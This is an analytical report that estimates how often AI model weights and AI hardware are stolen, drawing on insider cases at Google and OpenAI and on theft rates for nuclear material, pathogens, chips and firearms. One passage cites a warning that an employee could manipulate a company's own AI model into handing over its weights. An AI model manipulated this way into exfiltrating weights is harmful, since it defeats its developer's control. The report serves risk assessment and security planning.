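New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 listed theft of a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, so it too is likely to miss a quiet theft.

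The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to report theft specifically. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show compliance, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights. These reports are not public either.

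American securities rules make public disclosure more likely for listed companies, which must announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The loss of a flagship model would be hard to call immaterial. The attorney general can allow a delay for national security, and the requirement does not apply to privately held developers.

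All of these rules apply only once a developer has discovered the theft, but they could still raise the number of known cases. Regulators' summaries for 2027 may include weight incidents that would previously have stayed private, so an analyst comparing 2027 with earlier years would have to separate increased reporting from any increase in theft.

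## Theft by insiders

An insider uses authorised access, as an employee, contractor, driver or inspector, to steal or to help a thief. Insiders need their own estimate because companies build most of their defences to keep strangers out. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, describes the company's guards, cameras, badge-controlled floors, two-factor logins and file-transfer logging. Ding had a badge and a login, and his job gave him access to the kind of documents he later copied.

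Exposure to insider theft should be measured in person-years of access, because the opportunity depends mostly on how many people have access and for how long. Value shipped is a suitable measure for freight. If 500 people have access for two years, the exposure is 1,000 person-years. A company that doubles its staff may double this exposure even if its building and firewall stay the same.

### Linwei Ding at Google

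Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. From May 2022 until the spring of 2023, he copied confidential documents to a personal cloud account. The documents described Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a custom network card, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In the same period, without telling Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began to found another.

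Reports of how much he took vary widely. The first indictment covered more than 500 files. A later one alleged more than 1,000, and the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). All of this counts as one case when calculating a rate of theft per person.

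Google took about 19 months to discover the first uploads, even though its systems logged file transfers. In early December 2023 it noticed a new upload to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. He resigned on 26 December, having already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

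Three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had pitched to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge while Ding was in China.

Google might never have investigated Ding if he had been more discreet. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" with the technology he allegedly stole. An employee who quietly took the same files to a new job would have been much harder to catch, so the case is poor evidence that companies find most thefts of this kind, even when they keep good logs.

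In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had that intent or knowledge, but left the trade-secret convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

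In his ruling, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. At the sentencing on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution.

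Ding's case therefore counts as a proven insider theft but not as proven espionage. The Justice Department announced the verdict as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, so a list compiled from press releases would probably count the case as proven espionage.

### Cases at xAI and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, accusing him of taking confidential information. The following month it sued OpenAI, claiming that several former employees had taken secrets, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left for jobs there. On 15 June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI and barred xAI from refiling it.

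The judge found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The ruling concerned OpenAI's responsibility and does not settle whether Li took anything from xAI, so the case is best counted as an allegation in a civil suit.

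The most serious open case is at OpenAI, where staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He had no authority to attend meetings in that room. AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

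Prosecutors now say that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, covering dozens of meetings over three weeks (Antena 3, *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying a Financial Times report). OpenAI believes the recorder had been in place for only about two days when staff found it, which allows at most about 48 hours of audio. If the 160-hour figure is right, most of the recordings were made earlier. Prosecutors also say that he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox (Moon 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

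Prosecutors have tried to connect the recordings to Saudi Arabia. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they say that a member of the Saudi royal family urged Alfozan to come home and join a national AI project, and that agents arrested him three days before a one-way flight to Riyadh. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say the government has no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

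OpenAI also fired three researchers in October after concluding that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026). The researchers published a letter warning that the abrupt dismissals could discourage employees from raising safety concerns. The article reports no accusation of theft against them, so they do not belong in a count of insider thefts.

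### Designs and know-how are easier to take than weights

None of these cases is known to involve model weights. Ding took designs, xAI's complaint concerned source code and other confidential information, and the allegations against Alfozan concern conversations and documents.

Know-how is probably the easiest thing for an employee to steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, points out that some insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Such knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, whereas weights are a file that a company can keep in a few places and let very few people copy.

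Weights are also much larger than the files Ding took. Even at 10 megabytes each, his 500 files would total 5 gigabytes. A frontier model takes up terabytes, at least 200 times as much. Google's monitoring failed to stop Ding, but it might have stopped a transfer of that size.

These cases show that some employees of AI companies are willing to take secrets, and that companies can be slow to notice. They are much weaker evidence about whether such a person could get model weights out. An estimate of weight theft should multiply the rate at which insiders try by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a company expects 0.04 attempts a year and its controls stop nine in ten, it should expect 0.004 successful thefts a year.

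### Drivers, warehouse staff, sales staff and inspectors

Insiders can also help thieves steal hardware or help buyers evade export controls. The table covers the four large diversion prosecutions and the ten thefts of data-centre equipment and other computer hardware described earlier, including the one in which the thieves got only sand.

| Insider's role | Thefts, out of 10 | Diversion prosecutions, out of 4 | Strength of the evidence |
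|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | possibly 1 (Oakland) | 0 | unknown whether the driver was genuine |
| Warehouse or airport staff | 1 (São Paulo) | 0 | suspected |
| Manufacturer's managers or sales staff | 0 | 1 (Supermicro) | charged |
| Others linked to manufacturers or shippers | 0 | 1 (Taiwan) | charged |
| Inspectors | 0 | possibly 1 (Taiwan) | accused |

No insider conviction has been reported in any of the 14 cases. The one guilty plea, in Operation Gatekeeper, came from a company that was buying chips to smuggle.

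In São Paulo, security footage reportedly shows two subcontracted forklift operators taking part in the theft and a third person letting them through airport security. The man who collected the Salt Lake City load was only posing as a driver, so he counts as an outsider. The Oakland case could involve insiders or outsiders, because police have not confirmed whether the truck belonged to the carrier whose logo was on it.

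Investigators suspect or have charged insiders in 3 of the 14 cases, or 4 if the Oakland driver was genuine. Of those three, the São Paulo theft accounts for less than 1% of the value stolen in the ten thefts. The Supermicro and Taiwanese diversion cases account for about 60% of the value that allegedly reached China in the four prosecutions, or almost 90% if the Supermicro figure is $2.5 billion.

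The low share for theft may only reflect how few thefts police have solved. Prosecutors in a smuggling case have identified the defendants and can say who employed them, but police investigating a missing truck often don't know who drove it, let alone who told the thieves when it would leave. The December 2024 theft happened within a day of the chips' scheduled delivery, so the thieves may have had a tip from an insider, but they could also have hacked an email account or guessed. Thieves in Fremont stole two trailers of sand, which suggests they had no good source inside.

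The higher share for diversion is easier to explain, because a smuggler needs somebody to approve the sale and accept the buyer's account of where the servers are. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to submit to inspections, but that local salespeople at Nvidia and Supermicro, who have an incentive to sell, often carry them out. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

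### Finding a rate per person

Americans with security clearances are the obvious comparison group, because the government vets them and prosecutes those it catches spying. Millions of people hold clearances, and there are usually no more than a handful of espionage prosecutions a year. In round figures, three cases a year among three million people is a rate of one per million person-years. This order-of-magnitude estimate leaves out spies who escape detection, so the true rate is higher.

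The AI-company cases can also give a rate, but it depends on who counts as having access. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files he copied, according to Bloomberg Government. The indictment said that Google restricted the trade secrets to a smaller group whose work required them. The table shows how the rate changes with the size of the group, using six years of exposure at Google. The group of 10,000 and OpenAI's staffing are assumptions.

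| Group | Cases | Person-years | Rate | Expected cases per year among 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared Americans, round figures | 3 | 3 million | 1 per million | 0.002 |
| Google, 160,000 people with access | 1 | 960,000 | about 1 per million | 0.002 |
| Google, 10,000 people with access | 1 | 60,000 | 1 per 60,000 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI, 3,000 staff on average for four years | 1 (alleged) | 12,000 | 1 per 12,000 | 0.17 |

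The Google and OpenAI rates are too high for the whole industry, because the table includes those companies only because they had a case. A fair rate would also count the staff of developers with no known case. But Google nearly missed Ding, so other companies have probably missed someone, and undetected cases raise the true rate.

Surveys of insider incidents cover many companies, but they often define an incident very broadly, and many include honest mistakes and stolen passwords. If breaches of company policy count as incidents, OpenAI had at least four in the autumn of 2026, only one of which was an alleged theft.

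Surveys also tend to report the share of companies that had at least one incident, which has to be combined with company size to estimate the rate per person. Suppose half of all companies with 10,000 employees report an incident in a given year. The expected number per company is then −ln(0.5), or 0.69, which is one per 14,000 person-years. If one incident in ten was deliberate theft, the rate of theft would be one per 140,000 person-years.

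### Vetting and shorter access lists

A rate of one case per 50,000 person-years is a reasonable illustration, since it lies between the extremes in the table above. For a company where 2,000 people have access, the expected number of cases is 2,000 ÷ 50,000, or 0.04 a year. The chance of at least one case over five years is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. The next table shows how these figures change if the company cuts its access list to 200 people, or if better vetting halves the rate.

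| People with access | Rate per person-year | Expected cases per year | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 per 50,000 | 0.04 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 1 per 100,000 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 200 | 1 per 50,000 | 0.004 | 2% |
| 200 | 1 per 100,000 | 0.002 | 1% |

Cutting the number of people with access helps more than vetting, mainly because a tenfold cut seems more achievable than vetting that stops nine in ten thieves. Background checks before hiring might not have stopped Ding, who began copying files three years after he joined Google, around the time a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. Alfozan had been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020 and, according to a LinkedIn profile, had worked at Meta and Microsoft. Checks during employment, such as reviews of unusual downloads and outside business interests, would have had a better chance of stopping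 Ding.

A shorter list may help less than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes that the remaining 200 people are as likely to steal as the other 1,800 were. A foreign government that wants the weights would concentrate its recruitment on those 200, so the rate of theft per person could rise as the list shrinks. The list may also be wrong, as the dispute over who could open Google's files suggests.

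The rate for cleared staff probably underestimates the rate at an AI company that hires without clearances, partly because clearance screens out some risky applicants and comes with the threat of very long prison sentences. Ding faced a maximum of ten years on each trade-secret count but received less than one year in total.

The rate also covers only spying, but an AI employee can profit from stolen secrets by joining a rival or founding a company, without any contact with a foreign government. Ding would not appear in a count of spies, because his espionage convictions were overturned. Many cleared people also never handle anything that a foreign government would pay much for, whereas anyone with access to frontier weights does.

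High pay gives employees a reason to stay, at least while they expect more of it. CBS News reports that Alfozan earned $385,000 a year and received a $2.2 million equity grant. According to prosecutors, he told his Saudi contact that he would not leave until his stock had vested. Equity may delay a departure without making the employee more loyal.

### Insiders compared with remote intruders

Remote intrusion is arguably a bigger threat to model weights than theft by insiders. No employee of a leading developer is publicly known to have stolen its weights, and the one known leak that began with a theft, at NovelAI, was a break-in. A hacker abroad can try many companies repeatedly with little risk of arrest, while an employee usually gets one attempt, leaves records under their own name and risks a well-paid career. It is also much easier for a developer to reduce the number of people who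 can copy the weights than to remove every flaw from its software.

The public record is weak support for this view, though, because a case of an insider passing weights to a government would probably not become public. LLaMA and Miqu also leaked through outside researchers and customers, who are insiders if the term covers everyone with lawful access.

Remote intrusion and insider theft can overlap. The group that used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission reportedly included a contractor's employee but also relied on hacked information, so an analyst could put the case in either category. The best record would count the incident once and note who had lawful access and how the others got in.

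An employee without permission to copy model weights might still control an AI agent that has it. Transformer's article *Internal AI deployments have people worried* warns that a malicious employee could manipulate a company's own model into handing its weights to a foreign government. A rate of theft per person with access would miss such cases unless it counted everyone who could direct such an agent.

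Insiders' share of the theft risk depends mainly on how well a developer keeps outsiders out. Suppose the chance of a successful remote theft is 5% a year, and that insiders make 0.04 attempts a year, of which one in ten succeeds. Insiders would then account for about 7% of expected thefts. If the developer cut the remote risk to 0.5% and did nothing about insiders, their share would rise to 44%. The 5% is invented for the example, but whatever the numbers, insiders' share rises when a developer reduces only the remote risk.

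## Theft rates for nuclear material, pathogens and other guarded goods

Too few data centre robberies and thefts of model weights are known to calculate a reliable rate for the AI industry. Estimators often use a base rate instead, meaning the rate observed in a comparable group of cases. Governments and companies have counted thefts of nuclear material, dangerous pathogens, computer chips and firearms for decades, so each of these could serve as the comparison.

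### Choosing a comparison

The number of thefts that anyone knows about depends on how often thieves try, how often they succeed, and how often the theft comes to light:

known thefts per unit of exposure = attempts × share that succeed × share that become known

If one site in 100 faces a theft attempt each year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and half of the successful thefts become known, the known rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one known theft per 2,000 site-years. A poorly guarded good could have the same rate because thieves ignore something nobody would buy.

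Five traits help in judging whether the theft rate for another guarded good also applies to AI hardware or model weights. Value per kilogram and a ready buyer affect how often thieves try, and guarding affects how often they succeed. Whether a stock check would reveal a loss and whether a thief can take a copy affect how many thefts become known.

| Goods | Value per kilogram | Ready buyer | Would a stock check reveal a loss? | Guarding | Can a thief take a copy? |
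|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers in transit | thousands of dollars | yes | yes, when the load fails to arrive | light to moderate | no |
| AI servers in a cluster | thousands of dollars | yes | yes for servers, less surely for spare parts | strong | no |
| Model weights | no useful figure | a few states and rival companies | no | varies by developer | yes |
| Weapons-usable nuclear material | no open price | very few | only above the measurement error | strong, but weak in Russia in the 1990s | no |
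| Industrial and medical radioactive sources | low if sold as scrap | scrap dealers | yes | light | no |
| Dangerous pathogens | no open price | very few | poorly | strong | yes |
| Computer chips in the 1990s | high | yes | yes | light at first | no |
| Firearms at dealers | hundreds of dollars | yes | yes, by serial number | moderate | no |

An eight-chip server weighs about 150 kg. It is worth roughly $3,700 a kilogram at the US price of $550,000, and $20,000 a kilogram at the $3 million that Chinese sellers were asking in November 2026. The average load in CargoNet's second-quarter data was worth $564,009, or $28 a kilogram if it filled a trailer with 20 tonnes of goods. Gold has recently sold for more than $100,000 a kilogram, but it is also easier to carry than a server, which a thief would need at least a trolley and a van to move.

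### Nuclear and radioactive material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, has one of the longest-running incident records. Since 1993, governments have reported nuclear and other radioactive material found outside official control to its Incident and Trafficking Database. It had recorded 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). These include illegal possession, attempted sales and unauthorised dumping as well as theft.

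| IAEA's judgement of the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| connected, or probably connected, with trafficking or malicious use | 359 | 8% |
| undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| not connected, or probably not | 3,147 | 68% |

The middle row is large because it holds every incident in the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* for which the reporting government gave too little information to determine whether it was trafficking. The number of trafficking cases could therefore be anywhere from 359 to 1,479.

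Only about 14% of the incidents reported to the IAEA involved nuclear material (uranium, plutonium or thorium). Most of the items governments reported stolen or lost were radioactive sources from industrial or medical equipment, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*. The IAEA thinks thieves take these devices because they look valuable, either for resale or as scrap metal.

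Incidents involving weapons-usable material are much rarer. At the end of 2019, the IAEA database held 290 trafficking cases, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. That is 14 cases in 27 years, or about one every two years. This count may be slightly too high, because the article does not give the level of enrichment, and ordinary reactor fuel is also enriched uranium but can't be used in a bomb without further processing.

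Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, and his colleagues have concluded that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They also found that in most seizures of weapons-usable material, the owner had not noticed anything missing.

In the standard example, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research plant near Moscow, took about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium over several months in 1992, in amounts small enough to pass as normal processing loss. Police found him by chance when they arrested acquaintances of his for an unrelated theft. A company that counts whole servers has no such margin of error, although it may tolerate some unexplained losses of memory modules. A developer whose monitoring flags only very large file transfers would have much the same weakness as Smirnov's plant.

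#### A rate per facility

Calculating a theft rate requires the number of sites where a theft could have happened. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reports that the IAEA carried out verifications at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2025. If the number of sites had been the same since 1993, 14 incidents in 27 years would be about one per 2,700 facility-years. But most of those sites hold nothing that could be used in a bomb. If one in ten does, the rate is about one per 270 facility-years.

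Both figures are very rough. Some of the seized material probably came from Soviet weapons plants that the IAEA never inspected, so the thefts and the sites do not fully match. Several seizures may also come from a single theft. Incidents with medical and industrial radioactive sources are far more numerous, but the database does not count the hospitals, factories and building sites that hold these sources, so it cannot be used to calculate a theft rate for them.

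The yearly totals, like CargoNet's, need careful interpretation. Governments reported 236 incidents in 2025 and 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older incidents, according to the American Nuclear Society. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025, and the others may have had no incidents or may not have reported them.

Trafficking counts have the same problem. The IAEA (2024) counted six cases for 2023 and the IAEA (2025) counted three for 2024. Yet the running total rose by 69 from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025, so the other four years must have averaged 15 cases each, unless the agency reclassified older cases. Treating 2024 as a typical year would put the rate at about a quarter of the six-year average.

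#### Thefts in transit

The database is more useful for comparing goods on the move with goods in storage. It contains 730 thefts and attempted thefts, and almost 55% of them, or about 400, happened during transport, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Governments have not recovered the material in more than 59% of the transport cases, or about 240. Physics Today reports that investigators confirmed a link to trafficking in only about 4% of all the thefts. Many of the thieves probably wanted the vehicle and did not know what was inside it.

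How much riskier transport is per day depends on how much time the devices spend on the road. If an average device spends 2% of its time in transport, then 55% of thefts in that time means that the daily risk is about 60 times higher than in storage:

(0.55 ÷ 0.02) ÷ (0.45 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 60

If the devices travel 20% of the time, as a portable gauge used on building sites might, the same formula gives a ratio of about five. Both percentages are assumptions.

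These ratios help estimate how much safer an AI server becomes once it is installed, which the freight data left open. If installed hardware faced the same daily risk as hardware on the road, thieves would take about 1.3% of it a year. Dividing by five gives 0.26%, which on $200 billion of hardware is $520 million a year. That is more than two-thirds of CargoNet's estimate for all stolen cargo in 2025, and operators could hardly have kept such losses out of the news. Dividing by 60 gives 0.02%, or about $43 million a year, which is more consistent with the public record. Even this assumes that a data centre is no better protected, relative to a truck, than a hospital store room or a contractor's shed.

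#### Diversion by the owner

Nuclear material is the only good compared here that has an international inspection system designed to catch diversion by its lawful owner. The IAEA checks that governments have not moved material from civilian use into weapons. Sada El-Balad reports that in 2025 the agency had wider inspection rights in 138 of the states with comprehensive agreements. It concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of these states. In the other 63, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether there was any undeclared material.

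Inspections of AI servers have the same limit, since finding every declared server in place does not show whether the buyer has undeclared ones. The IAEA also makes about two verifications per site each year with its own staff, whereas chip sellers do much of their own checking. A low rate of detected nuclear diversion would therefore be weak evidence about how often chips are diverted. The IAEA's conclusions are also judgements about whole countries, so they cannot be converted into a rate per shipment.

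### Pathogens

The United States keeps a stricter record of dangerous pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold listed organisms and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Holders must immediately report any theft, loss or release. Theft means unauthorised taking, and loss means failure to account for the material. A release is an escape from containment or an incident that exposes a worker. The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies for access. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024.

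| Annual report | Registered entities | Thefts | Losses | Releases or possible exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 276 | 0 | 8 | 177 |
| 2017 | 263 | 0 | 9 | 199 |
| 2020 | 244 | 0 | 13 | 158 |
| 2021 | 233 | 0 | 8 | 177 |
| 2023 | 226 | 0 | 8 | 215 |
| 2024 | 230 | 0 | 9 | 273 |
| Total | 1,472 entity-years | 0 | 55 | 1,199 |

A registered entity is a university, company or government body, which may have several laboratories. The losses work out at one per 27 entity-years. Almost all of them were paperwork mistakes, so a combined figure for "theft or loss" makes it look as if pathogens go missing quite often. In 2024, eight of the nine losses were records errors, such as staff using or destroying samples without updating the inventory. In the ninth, the laboratory recovered the missing material. The FBI investigated 12 losses reported for 2015 and attributed them all to records errors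 or to samples that staff had sterilised as waste by mistake, according to Avian Flu Diary (2016).

The release column includes reports from laboratories outside the programme, such as hospital laboratories that find anthrax in a patient's sample, because they must report releases too. They accounted for 190 of the 273 releases in 2024. The 230 registered entities accounted for the other 83, or about one each every three years. Dividing all 273 releases by 230 would wrongly give more than one a year each.

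The true theft rate could be above zero even though there were no thefts in 1,472 entity-years. If it were one per 490 entity-years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. Rates much higher than that are therefore unlikely, but the record is too short to establish whether the rate is one per 1,000 or one per 100,000.

The programme also publishes the number of people with access, which was between 8,121 and 8,902 in the four most recent years in the table. Those years add up to about 34,000 person-years without a reported theft. At the illustrative insider rate used earlier for AI companies, one theft per 50,000 person-years, the expected number of thefts would be 0.7 and the chance of seeing none would be about 50%, so the absence of reported thefts is no evidence against that rate.

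#### Thefts that the record could miss

There are several reasons to doubt the zero. Laboratories report their own incidents, and federal reviewers have warned that those with no reports for years may be failing to report. If an employee took a vial and recorded it as sent to the steriliser, the record would look the same as an honest mistake. Laboratories can also hold material that their records don't account for, and nobody would notice if it were stolen. In 2024 the programme told the FBI about two discoveries of material that was outside its registered space or missing from the inventory.

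Someone who removes a tiny sample of a pathogen can grow as much as they want elsewhere, and the original culture looks untouched. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, and that the anthrax came from a flask he kept. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court has tested that conclusion. Investigators traced the flask through the genetics of the spores in the letters. No stock check had pointed to it, and investigators could trace it only because the letters had been sent.

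The number of opportunities for theft is better known for shipments. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories made 3,412 transfers of these agents and toxins, with one confirmed loss and no reported thefts. That 0.03% loss rate is not comparable with the 0.05% of value that thieves take from AI hardware freight, because a package that a carrier mislays has not been stolen. The absence of thefts is only weak evidence that these shipments are stolen less often than AI hardware. If thieves had stolen one shipment in 2,000, the rate for AI hardware, there would still have been an 18% chance of no thefts among 3,412.

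### The chip robberies of the 1990s

Unlike pathogens and uranium, which have few buyers, computer parts had many in the 1990s, and thieves robbed factories, warehouses and offices to get them. CFO's *Stop Thief* (1997) reported that the average loss in a hardware theft had risen from $5,000 in 1991 to $750,000. The figures came from the Technology Theft Prevention Foundation, a non-profit founded by the insurer Chubb.

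That is a 150-fold increase in about six years, or 2.3-fold each year. Part of it may reflect a change in which thefts the foundation heard about. A stolen office computer would have cost about $5,000 in 1991, whereas $750,000 is more like the loss from a warehouse robbery, and companies are more likely to report a robbery to an insurer. Still, thieves evidently moved to bigger targets, as Verisk says cargo thieves have done in 2026.

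Dertouzos, Larson and Ebener (1999) drew attention to the indirect costs of hardware theft in *The Economic costs and implications of high-technology hardware theft*, a RAND study for two industry groups, the International Electronics Security Group and the American Electronics Association. According to Next TV's *Another Tech Dilemma*, these costs included late deliveries to customers and the loss of confidential data on computers stolen from offices. The same costs apply to AI hardware. A missing load can delay a whole cluster, and a server stolen from a running data centre might have model weights on its drives, in which case the theft would count as both hardware theft and weight theft.

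None of the totals from that period gives a loss rate that an analyst could safely apply to accelerators. Computing's *US manufacturers fall foul thieves* put the cost to American manufacturers and their customers at more than $5 billion a year, including indirect costs. The foundation's figure of almost $8 billion also included stolen intellectual property and trade secrets. An analyst would need the value of the stolen goods alone to compare either figure with the 0.05% for AI freight.

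CFO also reported estimates that theft added $43 to $150 to the price of a new PC. If a typical PC cost $2,000, that was 2% to 7.5% of the price, or 40 to 150 times the AI freight rate. Manufacturers sold about 80 million PCs worldwide in 1997, so the surcharge would total $3.4 billion to $12 billion a year. Both industry totals fall in that range, which suggests the surcharge also includes indirect costs. The surcharge is better read as an upper limit on what a badly protected industry might lose than as a theft rate. An insurer's foundation and an industry that wanted more police help also had reasons to prefer high estimates.

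### Firearms and missing stock

Licensed gun dealers in the United States must report a theft or loss within 48 hours of discovering it. Every gun has a serial number, and stolen guns are easy to sell. In principle, these features make firearms one of the best comparisons for accelerators.

ATF, the federal agency that licenses gun dealers, sorts thefts from them by method. A robbery involves force or threatened force, a burglary involves unlawful entry, and a larceny is any other unlawful taking from the dealer's stock. ATF separately reports guns that are missing from inventory. These categories would suit AI hardware well. The rammed escorts in California were robberies, and the Bay Area warehouse thefts were burglaries. A technician's theft of a memory module would be recorded as a larceny if someone saw it and as missing inventory otherwise.

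Unrecognized employee theft tends to fall into the last category. Suppose 1,000 dealers report ten burglaries in a year and 100 cases of missing guns. Counting only burglaries, the theft rate is 1% per dealer-year. If employees stole the guns in one missing-stock case in ten, and the rest were clerical errors, the rate is 2%. Counting all the missing stock as stolen would give 11%. For select agents, the FBI examined each loss and determined whether it was a theft, as far as the records allowed, but few companies would ask the FBI to investigate a missing memory module.

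Applying this to real dealers requires the number of incidents and the number of licensed dealers in each year, and ATF's categories alone provide neither. Any series would also need to be checked for breaks, since ATF changed its policy on investigating dealer thefts in July 2018, during the 2017 to 2021 period its analysis covers.

### Accelerators in transit

Freight data on AI hardware itself, with losses of about 0.05% of value, is still the best starting point for trucks and warehouses. The figures borrowed from other goods are no better measured, and none matches on all five traits. Radioactive sources are fairly similar in how thieves reach them on the road, but they have no comparable buyers. The 1990s chip thefts match on value and buyers, and they show how quickly losses can grow once thieves learn what the goods are worth.

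If the loss rate for AI freight doubled every year, slightly slower than average losses grew in the 1990s, it would rise from 0.05% to 0.4% in three years. An insurer who priced a three-year policy at today's rate would be charging far too little by the end. AI servers are harder to steal and resell than memory chips because they carry serial numbers, weigh far more, and need a buyer with a suitable power supply. But a smuggler who can deliver purchased servers can also deliver stolen ones.

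### Guarded clusters

A large AI data centre has guards, access controls and an inventory, like a registered laboratory or a nuclear site, so theft rates at those two kinds of site give a starting range. The table applies each rate to one site and to an operator with 20 sites, both over five years, using the formula from the earlier warehouse example.

| Borrowed rate | One site, five years | 20 sites, five years |
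|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material, all IAEA sites: 1 per 2,700 facility-years | 0.2% | 4% |
| Pathogens, highest rate that fits the record: 1 per 490 | 1% | 18% |
| Nuclear material, if one site in ten holds it: 1 per 270 | 2% | 31% |
| Pathogen rate raised tenfold for the ready buyers: 1 per 49 | 10% | 87% |

The first three rows are probably too low for accelerators, because many people can sell a GPU and hardly anyone can sell uranium or anthrax. Nobody has measured how much difference a buyer makes, so the tenfold increase in the last row is a guess. Press reports allow a rough check. If there are 300 large AI sites worldwide, one theft per 49 site-years means about six thefts a year. The press reports almost none, but operators have reasons to keep thefts quiet, so six small ones a year are possible. One theft per 490 site-years would mean one about every 20 months, which is more consistent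 with the lack of reports.

The best comparison also depends on the size of the theft. A laboratory thief needs only a vial, whereas a data centre thief could take one memory module or a truckload of servers. Theft rates at firearms dealers are a better guide to small thefts by staff, because dealers also stock goods that one person can carry and sell. The nuclear and pathogen rates are a closer match for thefts of whole servers, since the thief has to get past the guards or recruit an insider.

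### Why none of these rates fits model weights

Of these goods, pathogens are the most like model weights, since both can be copied and have few buyers. There are good reasons not to apply the upper limit on pathogen theft rates to weights, but doing so would give a developer with weights at five sites at most about a 1% chance of theft a year.

A pathogen thief has to be in the laboratory or have help from somebody who is, so guards, locked freezers and FBI checks on about 9,000 people cover most of the ways in. Remote intruders can steal model weights without such access, and the number of attempts they make does not depend on the number of buildings, so a rate per site has little meaning for weights. A rate per copy or per person with access would be better, but none of the records above contains anything equivalent for remote intruders.

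Stock checks also cannot reveal that a developer's weights have been copied. A stolen gun is missing from a numbered list, and a precise enough weighing would have revealed even Smirnov's theft of uranium. A laboratory that loses part of a culture may notice that a tube has been opened. Copying weights leaves a trace only in the developer's logs, which the thief may be able to avoid or alter. The share of thefts that become known affects the observed rate more than any other factor, and it is also the factor that differs most between weights and the other goods compared.

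Stolen weights are also harder to recover than stolen uranium. When police seize uranium, the thief no longer has it, but if they seized a drive of stolen weights, they would have no way of knowing how many other copies existed. One theft is therefore enough to lose control of a model for good, so a rate that averages many small losses, as the freight figure does, is the wrong measure of this risk.

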